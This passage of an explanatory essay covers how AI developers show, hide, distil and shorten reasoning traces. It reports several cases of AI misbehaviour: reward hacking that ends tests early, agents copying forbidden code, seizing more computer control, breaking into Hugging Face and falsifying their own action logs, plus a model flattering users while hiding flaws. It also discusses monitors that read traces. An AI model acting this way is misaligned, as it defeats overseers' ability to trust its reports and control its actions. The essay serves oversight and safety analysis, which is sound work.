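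This diagnosis was an inference, since different companies' tokens are not the same size and nostalgebraist could not make o3-mini write more to see whether it would then succeed. Nostalgebraist still moved the task to Claude because it was easier to write good prompts for Claude, despite having no particular reason to think it was the smarter model.

A programmer with the same problem today would have different tools. Anthropic says customers can't set an explicit token budget for reasoning on its newest models and instead choose a general level of effort. OpenAI now offers levels above "high" on some models. Raising the level might have solved nostalgebraist's problem without anyone learning its cause.

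### Google replaces Gemini's raw thoughts

Until May 2025, Google showed the full reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models. It then replaced the traces with summaries. Ji_LingXuan, in *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, called the change a "fundamental downgrade" and asked for an explanation. The post drew 107 likes, and other users described what they had used the traces for:

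- One programmer read the start of a trace to see whether the model had misunderstood the request, then rewrote the request.
- The same programmer looked for long stretches of failed attempts, to decide what to delete from a conversation before continuing it.
- Another user checked that the model was following a set of standing instructions in every reply.
- A third found the trace franker than the answer, because the model would note a flaw in the user's work and then leave it out of a flattering reply.

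A summary may omit the detail a programmer is looking for, such as a misunderstood request or a concealed criticism. The summarizing model has no information about which detail the programmer needs, and that detail may seem too minor to keep.

Google largely accepted the complaints. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager named in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*, replied in *Massive Regression* that the value of raw thoughts was clear and that Google could explore restoring them in AI Studio. He defended the summaries in the consumer app, saying very few people read the reasoning there. He added that summaries were an improvement in the API, which had returned no raw thoughts for months. He could imagine raw thoughts becoming a critical requirement in the long term, as models do more work between a request and an answer.

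In another reply in *Massive Regression*, Google conceded that the summaries lacked the depth programmers needed to debug prompts. In a further reply, it said it had weighed the pros and cons of the decision, and it promised developers early notice of future changes. Google still kept the summaries. One likely reason is that competitors can train on raw traces.

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who co-authored the experiment with R1's exam answers, doubts that most users lost much. He told VentureBeat that users can't make sense of the volume of text these models produce, and that R1 wrote 30 pages of "pseudo-English" to solve a simple planning problem. He is probably right about most users, but the people complaining were a small group who did read the traces. A programmer can notice that the model misread the first line of a request without following all 30 pages.

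### What the main providers show

A provider can return the raw reasoning trace, a summary, an encrypted copy or nothing. The customer can't read an encrypted copy but can send it back with the next request so that the model can pick up its earlier reasoning.

| Provider and models | Raw trace | Summary | Encrypted trace | Date of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, hosted models | No | On request | Yes | November 2026 |
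| Anthropic, Claude models | No | On request for newer models, by default for some older ones | Yes | November 2026 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | No | Yes, as an experimental feature | Yes, for conversations that use tools | May 2025 |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss (open weights) | Yes | Not needed | Not needed | Undated guide |
| DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B (open weights) | Yes | Not needed | Not needed | 2025 |

According to Anthropic's 2025 guide *Extended thinking*, the company's interface began returning summaries of the model's reasoning with Claude 4, the generation after the model nostalgebraist chose. Asking a Claude model to repeat its reasoning in the answer may not get around this, because several recent models can refuse.

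OpenAI's reasoning summaries come with conditions. Vercel, whose service gives programmers access to models from several companies, documents a summary option for GPT-6 Astra. For some earlier models, customers had to verify their organization first, according to a reply on OpenAI's forum in *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*. The reply also acknowledged that o3 and o3-pro sometimes returned no summary, particularly when the request included tools. Programmers often most need to debug these requests, since a model with tools can take many wrong steps before it answers.

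OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells companies that host this open-weight model to return the raw trace unless the customer opts out, but says OpenAI's own hosted models will not offer this for the time being. Anyone who runs an open-weight model already has its trace, so a programmer who needs the trace can still get one by accepting a different model.

### Did customers leave?

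One Gemini user said they had cancelled their subscription and urged others to do the same. Another wrote that DeepSeek-R1 had become the more valuable model. In *Massive Regression*, a developer planned to switch models for every application unless the reasoning traces came back. These are only a few complaints from a thread that attracted unhappy users, some of whom were also angry about a drop in the quality of Gemini's answers.

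Google doesn't appear to have published figures on how many customers it lost. It kept the summaries, which suggests that the losses were bearable, but this is weaker evidence of how much customers valued the traces. OpenAI already hid its reasoning, and Anthropic stopped returning full traces starting with its next generation of models. Within months, customers who left Gemini over the change could not get equally visible reasoning from either company's latest models. Complaints about Claude Code's summarized reasoning continued in 2026, as in the Hacker News thread *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output*.

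### Logs and reruns as substitutes

Customers may also have stayed because they had other ways to find faults. When a model works as an agent, it carries out a task by using tools, such as a search engine or a program that edits files. The customer's own software usually runs these tools, so it can log every action and result without the provider's help.

Suppose a company's agent wrongly refuses a refund. The log shows that the agent looked up the order, opened the refund policy and refused, but not whether it misread the policy or the date of purchase. A readable reasoning trace might show that the agent took 3/4 to mean 4 March when the customer had bought the item on 3 April.

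The programmer could find this without a trace by testing possible causes, but only if someone thinks of the date format. Testing eight causes with ten runs each takes 80 runs. At 5 cents a run, that costs $4, and most of the expense is the programmer's time. If each run instead takes the agent three hours and costs $20, the same tests cost $1,600. A trace is therefore worth more for long tasks, which fits Kilpatrick's forecast that demand for raw thoughts could grow.

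Providers are starting to offer something between a log and a trace. Anthropic is testing short, readable progress updates that some Claude models write between actions. In its example, the model writes that it has found a missing step in handling an expired login and is about to add it. The update gives a programmer the reason for the next action while the rest of the reasoning stays hidden. If the updates are accurate, they will meet much of the remaining demand for traces.

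### Faulty rewards in training

The developer's own engineers debug the model and its training. If the software that scores answers during reinforcement learning can be fooled, training rewards the model for fooling it. The average score rises just as it would if the model were learning the task, so engineers can't detect the problem from the score alone.

In 2025, Baker and colleagues studied a model that was learning to write programs. It found a way to end a program before all the tests had run, which the scoring software counted as a pass. The plan often appeared in its reasoning trace, where a weaker model could flag it. An engineer could then repair the test.

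Tasks with no honest solution make the problem worse. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at an impossible task and is trained with DeepSeek's scoring formula. It cheats on one attempt, which gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the cheating attempt scores (1 − 0.0625) ÷ 0.24, or about 3.9. If eight other attempts had solved the task honestly, the same cheat would have scored only about 0.9. An impossible task can reinforce cheating about four times as strongly as a solvable one.

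OpenAI had this kind of problem in 2026. It reports that in one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent got access to the original, copied it and was rewarded. In another task, an agent had to produce a social-media post with a particular time on it, although its interface had no way to set the time. The agent took control of more of the computer than it was supposed to, changed the time and was also rewarded.

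OpenAI's engineers found such cases by searching traces, actions and answers from past training. OpenAI says the scale of its training runs makes it hard to ensure that every task can be solved in the intended way. Engineers who can search the reasoning for signs of cheating don't have to inspect every task by hand. But they keep this advantage only if they repair the task without penalizing the trace, so that the model doesn't learn to hide its plans.

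### What traces added after the Hugging Face incident

The faulty rewards mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Reasoning traces played little part in the discovery. OpenAI began investigating on 19 July, after a security tool flagged unusual activity on its network. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after being breached.

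The traces were more useful for explaining what had happened. OpenAI used them, together with the agents' actions and answers, to study millions of past runs. It found that cheating had increased over the training runs that produced the main model involved. In one of those runs, the model had also increasingly probed parts of the computer system outside its task. The rate of unauthorized communication between agents had stayed about the same, but more serious forms, such as sharing data, had risen sharply. From these findings, the engineers could identify particular rewards and tasks to fix.

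OpenAI could make some of the diagnosis without reading any reasoning. The test results and the agents' messages on an unauthorized message board were enough to show that impossible tasks had driven much of the behaviour. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board.

An outside team, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, also had access to the raw traces. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they studied about 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning. They matched messages on the board to the agents that wrote and read them, so they could follow how a plan developed from one agent to the next.

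Their most useful finding concerned the agents' motive for attacking Hugging Face. The agents had already worked out how to produce the test's answers without doing the tasks, and the scoring software would have accepted those answers, so a log of actions alone might not have explained why they went on to attack. They falsely believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents' messages to each other contained some of the same evidence, but an agent working alone would usually leave no messages.

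The traces also showed that agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their task. Clearer instructions would help if the agents had misunderstood the rules, but agents that knew the rules and ignored them need different training or tighter controls.

Traces can also help investigators check the logs. Wijk and colleagues found that agents falsified records of their own actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts, though only in small tests that were easy to spot. According to OpenAI, the models were very explicit in their traces about trying to deceive the automated graders. If agents get better at falsifying logs, their stated plans may be the best remaining evidence of what they did.

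It is less clear whether monitors need the trace to stop an attack. OpenAI says its current trace monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But in preliminary experiments, it also found that having a second model review an agent's riskier actions before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. Both results come from testing on an incident OpenAI already understood. Davies and Bearman want developers to report how much a monitor improves when it can read the trace as well as the actions. They argue that if the improvement becomes small, developers should reconsider how much priority to give to preserving traces.

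### Which demand is stronger

The developer's own engineers have a stronger reason than outside programmers to keep reasoning readable. An outside programmer who can't find a fault loses some hours of work and perhaps a product, and the developer loses at most one customer. But when OpenAI's training went wrong, the company stopped all work on the research model responsible and on models derived from it.

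OpenAI now plans to monitor the traces of every model connected to tools, and has announced that it is putting "significantly more compute resources" into the work. But before July its monitoring had focused on the company's internal use of coding agents, and it didn't cover the test in which the attack began. The company had the traces and a use for them, but left many unread until an incident made the consequences obvious. Its release of Astra, a less monitorable model, also shows that internal demand for readable reasoning has limits.

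Neither demand requires a person to read most of the text. Outside programmers could manage with something better than today's summaries, such as a model that has read the raw trace and can answer questions about it. They could ask, for example, whether the reasoning stopped before it finished a step. An answer of that kind would have explained nostalgebraist's problem, and the provider could have given it without showing the trace.

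The developer's engineers already rely on models to do most of the reading, because there is too much text for people. Many of the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation were millions of tokens long. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 hours to read a transcript of 2 million tokens (roughly 1.5 million words), and about 65 working years to read all 1,300 if they were that long. Wijk and colleagues had six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. They used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript.

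The agents made mistakes that the researchers did not always catch quickly. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and one failed to make clear that a change submitted to Hugging Face was malicious. The researchers could correct some of these errors because they could read parts of the transcripts themselves, though they found many extracts hard to understand without a lot of context.

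GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and accounted for about 5 percent of the agents. The researchers saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. If only another model can interpret a trace, people can't independently check that model's account. Engineers therefore still need to be able to read the traces they check by hand, but those are a small share of the total. A developer whose own models can interpret the rest may see little reason to keep every trace readable.

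## Training smaller models on reasoning traces, and guarding traces from rivals

A developer has a reason to keep some traces readable so that its engineers can use them for debugging, and it can also use hundreds of thousands of traces for distillation. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. One participant in the LessWrong thread expected distillation to favour reasoning in human language, because models can learn from each other's traces only if they share a medium. But competitors could also use the same traces to train their own models.

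### How a student learns from a trace

In early 2025 DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models by training existing Qwen models from Alibaba and Llama models from Meta on the roughly 800,000 samples it had prepared for R1 itself. A typical sample contains a question, a trace and an answer. For the reasoning questions, DeepSeek kept only traces that reached the right answer.

The student works through each sample one token at a time. Given the question and the teacher's text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the student so that the token the teacher actually wrote becomes more probable. The adjustments aim to reduce this quantity:

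loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Here n is the number of tokens in the teacher's text, and each p is the probability the student assigned to one of them. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the total that is then divided by n, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11.

A student model can learn much more from a trace than from an answer alone. In the earlier greatest common divisor example, the answer shows only that 1071 and 462 lead to 21. The trace also shows each division and remainder, so the student gets practice in a method that works for other numbers. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the samples averaged 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion in total. Mathematics and code account for 92 percent of those tokens.

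The supplement compares the six students with two leading models of 2024 that did not reason before answering. All of these scores are now history:

| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 | 38.9 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
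| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |

Even the smallest student beat both older models at mathematics, though it did worse than both at science and programming. The mathematics comparison favors the students, because any reasoning model had an advantage on these problems.

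A fairer comparison is with a small model trained without a teacher. DeepSeek gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science. It scored 47.0 on AIME and 40.2 on LiveCodeBench, far behind a student of the same size that was fine-tuned on R1's text without any reinforcement learning. Good traces are therefore valuable to any company that wants a capable small model. But the teacher still needs expensive training, and DeepSeek expected that progress at the frontier would still require larger models and more reinforcement learning.

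### Why text is a convenient medium

DeepSeek could train both Qwen and Llama students on R1's text, even though the two model families split text into tokens differently, because each student's own software could split the text. The vectors inside R1 would have been much harder to reuse. Another network's vectors may have a different length, and even when the lengths match, training can put the same information in different places, so the 200th number in one network has no particular relation to the 200th number in the other. A developer would have to train a translator between the two networks or use only students closely related to the teacher.

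Developers can also inspect and repair text before training on it, as DeepSeek did. Text also stays useful when a developer changes network designs, so DeepSeek could use R1's traces to train a model with a completely different structure.

All this favours text over vectors, but doesn't require text that people can follow. DeepSeek removed some traces because they were hard to read, and published no test of whether removing them made the remaining traces better training material.

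### Does a trace have to make sense to teach?

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. Before giving the path, each network wrote a trace in the format of A*, a standard search algorithm. The trace lists the squares the algorithm considers, with the distance travelled to each and an estimate of the distance left. A program can check every line of such a trace, which is impossible with R1's long prose traces.

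The researchers then shuffled the traces. Each maze kept its own correct path but came with the search record of an unrelated maze. They trained every network on 500,000 mazes and tested it on 1,000 new ones of the same kind:

| Trace paired with each maze in training | Correct paths, mazes without loops | Correct paths, cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | – |
| The maze's own search | 79.9% | 56.2% |
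| Another maze's search | 83.3% | 89.1% |

Training on traces helped a great deal, but shuffled traces, which had nothing to do with the problem, helped at least as much as genuine ones. Networks trained on shuffled traces never wrote a valid search for the maze they were given. Those trained on genuine traces usually did, though less often after further reinforcement learning. On the cave-like mazes, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 56.2 to 89.1 percent but lowered the share of correct answers with a valid trace from 81.1 to 43.4 percent.

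Valmeekam and colleagues also tried shuffling only some of the traces. Shuffling a small proportion lowered accuracy, but as they shuffled more, accuracy rose again until it matched or exceeded the original level. A position paper from the same group, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), suggests that a student model needs a consistent pattern to fit and that the pattern's meaning may not matter. On this evidence, a developer whose traces are mostly meaningful would still want to remove the corrupted ones.

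The main networks had about 380 million parameters and were trained on only one kind of puzzle, with no human language. A student model that has already been trained on human text might learn more easily from a sensible explanation than from a senseless one, but these networks lacked that background. The researchers reported largely similar results when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the mazes. However, mazes are very different from legal questions or debugging, where the student has to learn facts as well as a format.

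Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, used ordinary language. Their questions asked which events in a short passage happened at the same time. They trained four Qwen and Llama models on the same questions with four kinds of supporting text, and separately asked 25 people per kind to rate five examples:

| Supporting text | Could follow each step (out of 5) | Mental demand (higher is harder) | Value as training material |
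|---|---|---|---|
| R1's traces | 3.46 | 4.65 | Best for three of the four models |
| Summaries of those traces | 4.54 | 2.87 | In between |
| Explanations written afterwards | 4.28 | 2.92 | In between |
| Relevant facts extracted by an algorithm | 4.84 | 2.31 | Among the worst |

Bhambri and colleagues found that models usually learned best from the text that was hardest for people to follow. They conclude that developers should use traces for performance and write separate explanations for users. Doing so would remove a commercial reason to keep the trace readable.

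But R1's traces were still readable. People rated them above the middle of the scale, and DeepSeek had already trained R1 to write in one language. The traces were long and tiring to read, while the summaries were limited to 100 words, so the traces may have been better training data just because they contained more. The experiment shows that tidying and shortening a trace can make it less useful for training, but it didn't test equally detailed traces written in a private shorthand.

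### What the newer experiments add

Detail also mattered in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), which trained student models to carry out tasks on websites. A student trained on the teacher's full reasoning completed 41.5 percent of the tasks in WebArena, a standard test, while one trained without the reasoning completed 33.6 percent. Cutting each block of reasoning to 500 characters, about half the average length, lowered the score to 31.0 percent, and cutting it to 250 characters lowered it to 26.8 percent.

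The researchers' explanation is that a student model trained on reasoning that stops mid-thought may learn to stop there too. This explanation fits poorly with the idea that any consistent pattern will do, since a cut at a fixed length is fairly consistent. For this kind of task, at least, the reasoning had to be coherent.

The structure of the teacher's reasoning also seems to carry over to the student. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) examined which sentences in a trace received the most attention from a model. After a 3-billion-parameter student was trained on the traces of a 7-billion-parameter teacher, more of its attention went to the same sentences as the teacher's. This is evidence against the traces being mere filler, though shared attention doesn't prove that the student uses those sentences as a person would.

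The evidence on trace length is also mixed. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that wordy traces harm distillation, but the wordiest traces did best in the experiment on simultaneous events. The right length may depend on the student model. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) distinguishes what a trace contains from how easily a particular student can learn it. A correct derivation may be too hard for a student to learn, and a student can pick up a mistake because the wording is familiar.

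*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* also proposes a measure closer to a developer's needs: whether a weaker model can continue successfully from part of a trace. A developer has a direct commercial interest in its traces passing this test with the smaller models it trains on them. Those models learned mostly from human writing, so traces that suit them will probably stay close to human language for now. But the developer does not need the traces to be pleasant for people to read, and a smaller model that has picked up the larger model's shorthand could learn from traces that outsiders cannot follow.

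### OpenAI's reasons for hiding o1's trace

When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, it said it had decided to hide the model's reasoning trace from users after weighing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace. It wanted the model to reason freely, so it did not want to train the trace to follow company policy or please users, and it did not want to show users a trace without that training.

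OpenAI did not elaborate on the competitive advantage, but smaller models trained on R1's traces soon showed what a rival could gain from a strong model's reasoning. The summaries that OpenAI shows instead are less useful to a rival. In the experiment on simultaneous events, three of the four models learned less from summaries than from full traces. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* also found that a student model learned less from Gemini 3 Pro when Gemini had a large reasoning budget. The researchers suspect that Gemini then did more of its reasoning in a hidden step and put only a condensed version in the text the student trained on.

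A summary therefore lets a developer satisfy most customers while keeping back much of the trace's training value. Customers who need the full trace for debugging give developers a reason to show it, but so far developers have mostly withheld it.

### What Anthropic says its rivals took

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, and its terms forbid this use.

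| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | What the company was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use and vision, later also reasoning traces |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Hiding the raw trace did not end attempts to copy Claude's reasoning. Anthropic says that DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and that Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces. A model probably learns less from an account written afterwards than from the original trace, as three of the four models did in the experiment on simultaneous events, but the account may still be worth having.

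In the largest campaign, MiniMax sought examples of coding and tool use. Anthropic can't hide these, because a customer who pays for a coding agent has to receive the code. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in a February letter that Chinese companies had moved beyond extracting traces to a mixture of synthetic data, data cleaning and reinforcement-style training.

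In a later and larger accusation, reported by Lawfare, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators linked to Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Rivals can also avoid making accounts. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes foreign buyers purchasing logs of legitimate customers' conversations with the models.

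### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic bases its attributions on internet addresses, account data and reports from other companies, none of which outsiders can examine. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much a rival's model improved. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company could not measure them precisely. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges are fewer than a fifth of the samples it made with its own model for R1, though a small number of well-chosen examples could still be useful.

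In September the US government made a much stronger claim. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. That can't be right as written, because R1 came out months before GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that Anthropic's own figures, which by then covered seven Chinese companies, don't show how much China's AI industry depends on distillation.

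The accused companies have said little. None of the three named in February had responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's allegations either, according to Liu (2026) in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*. In the R1 supplement, DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages it used to train the base model contained many answers from OpenAI's models. It says it did not intentionally include OpenAI's synthetic data in the last phase of that training, but this denial doesn't cover the training stages that came after the base model.

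China's government has been more direct, replying that the country's AI sector made its progress independently after the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's technology for its Kimi K3 model (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Some researchers outside the government also objected, citing a lack of evidence and the model's technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026). American developers are also in an awkward position to complain, because many people accuse them of training on others' work without permission, as Computer Weekly notes.

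These disputes matter less to the incentive than they might seem to, because a developer that believes rivals are copying its traces will guard them whether or not the copying explains the rivals' success.

### Making traces harder to learn from

A developer that wants to show its model's reasoning without helping competitors train theirs could try to make the traces less useful for training. Researchers are studying ways to do this while keeping the answers correct. *Hiding in Plain Sight* proposes disrupting the sentences that contain most of the reasoning, in a way that anyone copying the traces would find hard to detect. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tests defences against a student model that can adapt by giving more weight to the traces that are most useful for its training.

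Altered traces can read as well as the originals. In examples from *The Distillation Game*, the unaltered teacher's traces were the most long-winded, while one defence produced shorter, more polished text that sometimes reached the same answer by a different valid route. A customer might even prefer that version, so here too the traces people like to read may differ from the ones that train a model well.

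In their advisory, the agencies tell American companies to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that make outputs less useful for illicit distillation without harming legitimate customers. But the two groups are hard to tell apart. A programmer who runs thousands of similar prompts to test a product may look like a distiller, and has no way of knowing that the responses have changed. If a developer alters the trace after the model has finished reasoning, anyone who uses it for debugging or oversight also won't see the original reasoning behind the answer.

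Reasoning that never becomes text offers stronger protection. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, observes that obscuring part of the reasoning can make a model harder to distil. A rival can't copy steps that appear in neither the trace nor the summary, or get the model to repeat them word for word, though it can still copy the model's answers and actions. Kahn mentions this protection as a side benefit of a design that also saves computation, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI chose the design to prevent copying. The protection still gives companies a commercial reason to make reasoning opaque.

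### Readable in private, hidden in public

Distillation gives a closed developer a reason to produce readable reasoning traces and keep them inside the company. Even within the company, this incentive for readability may apply to only a small part of what the developer's models write, because the teacher model doesn't have to be the one customers use.

Suppose, for illustration, that reasoning traces cost $10 per million tokens to generate. A training set the size of DeepSeek's would then cost about $43,000, or $430,000 if the developer discarded nine of every ten attempts. A large developer could easily pay that for readable traces, even if an opaque model could do the same reasoning for a tenth of the price. It would be much less willing to pay ten times as much for every customer's request, so it could keep a readable model to produce training data and sell an opaque one to customers.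 This works only while the readable model is about as capable as the opaque one. If the readable model falls behind, the developer may prefer to train smaller models on the opaque model's answers and whatever explanations the opaque model can write.

Open-weight developers can't keep their models' traces private, because anyone who downloads a model can run it and collect them. DeepSeek also released the six student models. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. OpenAI can't keep the traces of its own open-weight models private either, and the agencies' advisory lists gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled.

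Opaque reasoning would protect an open-weight developer less than a closed one. A rival with the weights can record the model's internal vectors and the probabilities it gives to every token, and try to train a student model on them. This would be harder than training on text, but the developer could not hide the data behind an interface. An open-weight developer might still adopt an opaque design to save computation, but it would lose traces that are easy to learn from, which encourage other people to build on its models.

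If open-weight developers start to worry about copying, their simplest defence is to stop releasing their best models. As long as they release them, anyone can train on those models' traces for free, and a closed developer that hides its own traces protects only what rivals could learn from them but not from the open ones.

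## The pressure to shorten reasoning text

A model writes a new reasoning trace for every customer request, while a developer generates the traces in a training set only once. Shorter traces would save computation on every request, so developers have a strong reason to train models to write less. Shorter text can still be readable, but some reasoning models already write traces that people can't follow, and researchers disagree about why.

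### What a million tasks cost

Every extra token takes another pass through the model. The model also stores intermediate results for every earlier token and reuses them at each step, so a longer trace takes up more memory. At 100 tokens a second, a user waits 100 seconds for a 10,000-token trace and 30 seconds for a 3,000-token one.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon, announced in September 2026, provides a current price. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, it costs $10 per million output tokens at launch. 24tv.ua's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that this is a promotional price, due to rise to $20. If Google charges for reasoning as output, as OpenAI does, a 10,000-token trace costs 10 cents at the launch price, and a 3,000-token trace costs 3 cents. A customer with a million tasks would pay:

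| Price per million output tokens | 10,000-token traces | 3,000-token traces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 (launch) | $100,000 | $30,000 | $70,000 |
| $20 (after the promotion) | $200,000 | $60,000 | $140,000 |

When a company charges by the token, shorter traces save its customers money but reduce its revenue. If computation costs Google half the launch price, it earns $50,000 after that cost on the long traces and $15,000 on the short ones. At the same price per token, it would have to sell more than three times as many tasks with short traces to earn the same amount. Such a company therefore has less reason to shorten traces than the table suggests, at least until a competitor offers the same answers for less.

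A company that sells a chatbot by monthly subscription has a more direct incentive to shorten reasoning text. The user pays the same fee however much the model writes, so the company keeps everything it saves on computation. Shorter traces also help any company with too few chips, since the same machines can serve more customers.

### Training a model to write less

Reinforcement learning on outcomes gives a model no reason to be brief. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that a correct answer earns the same reward after 50 tokens of reasoning as after 2,000, which inadvertently encourages models to write thousands. To counter this, developers can add a length penalty, which *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes as an extra term in the reward that favours shorter responses. A simple version is:

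reward = correctness − penalty rate × number of tokens

Suppose the penalty is 0.05 per 1,000 tokens. A correct answer then scores 0.5 after 10,000 tokens and 0.85 after 3,000, so training favours the shorter attempt.

This simple length penalty can teach a model to stop too early on hard questions. If all 16 attempts at a question are wrong, an attempt that stops after 1,000 tokens scores −0.05 and one that runs to 10,000 tokens scores −0.5. Training then makes short wrong attempts more likely, even though the question may have needed longer reasoning. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* notes earlier evidence that applying the length penalty only to correct answers can make training more stable. Wrong attempts then all score zero, whatever their length.

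*Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) identifies another problem with penalizing length only in correct answers, which arises in algorithms that score each attempt against its group. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each 4,000 tokens long, and the 12 wrong ones count as zero in the length calculation. The group average is then 1,000 tokens, so each correct attempt is treated as 3,000 tokens too long and loses credit, even though all four are the same length.

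Peng and colleagues' method compares correct attempts only with each other. It also weakens the length penalty when few attempts succeed, because a low success rate suggests that the question needs more reasoning. The method cut token use by about 60 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and by over 20 percent on the much harder AIME 2025. Accuracy stayed the same or improved. If a product's 10,000-token traces shrank by the same proportions, it would save about $60,000 per million easy tasks and over $20,000 per million hard ones at Argon's launch price.

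Cruder length penalties reduce accuracy more. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a penalty on the whole trace cut its length by over 56 percent on average, but accuracy on the MATH-500 problems fell by 3.9 percent. The researchers concluded that the penalty had removed steps the model needed. A fixed penalty for every step sharply reduced accuracy on AIME. Their method, which distributes the penalty unevenly among the steps, shortened the average trace from 4,676 to 3,486 tokens, with the same average accuracy as spreading the penalty evenly.

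Developers can also limit the length of reasoning text. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes one method that gradually tightens a token limit during training and another that controls the length when the model answers. A third, called L1, puts an instruction such as "Think for n tokens" in the prompt and penalizes the model during training if it does not follow the instruction. The same trained model can write a short trace for one customer and a long one for another.

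These results suggest that developers can remove a fifth to a half of the text from many traces with little loss of accuracy. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where software can check the answers. Shortening a legal analysis is riskier, because developers may have no reliable way to check during training whether a removed step mattered.

### Terse text and private shorthand

The calculation of the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 can be much shorter than full sentences and still be easy to follow:

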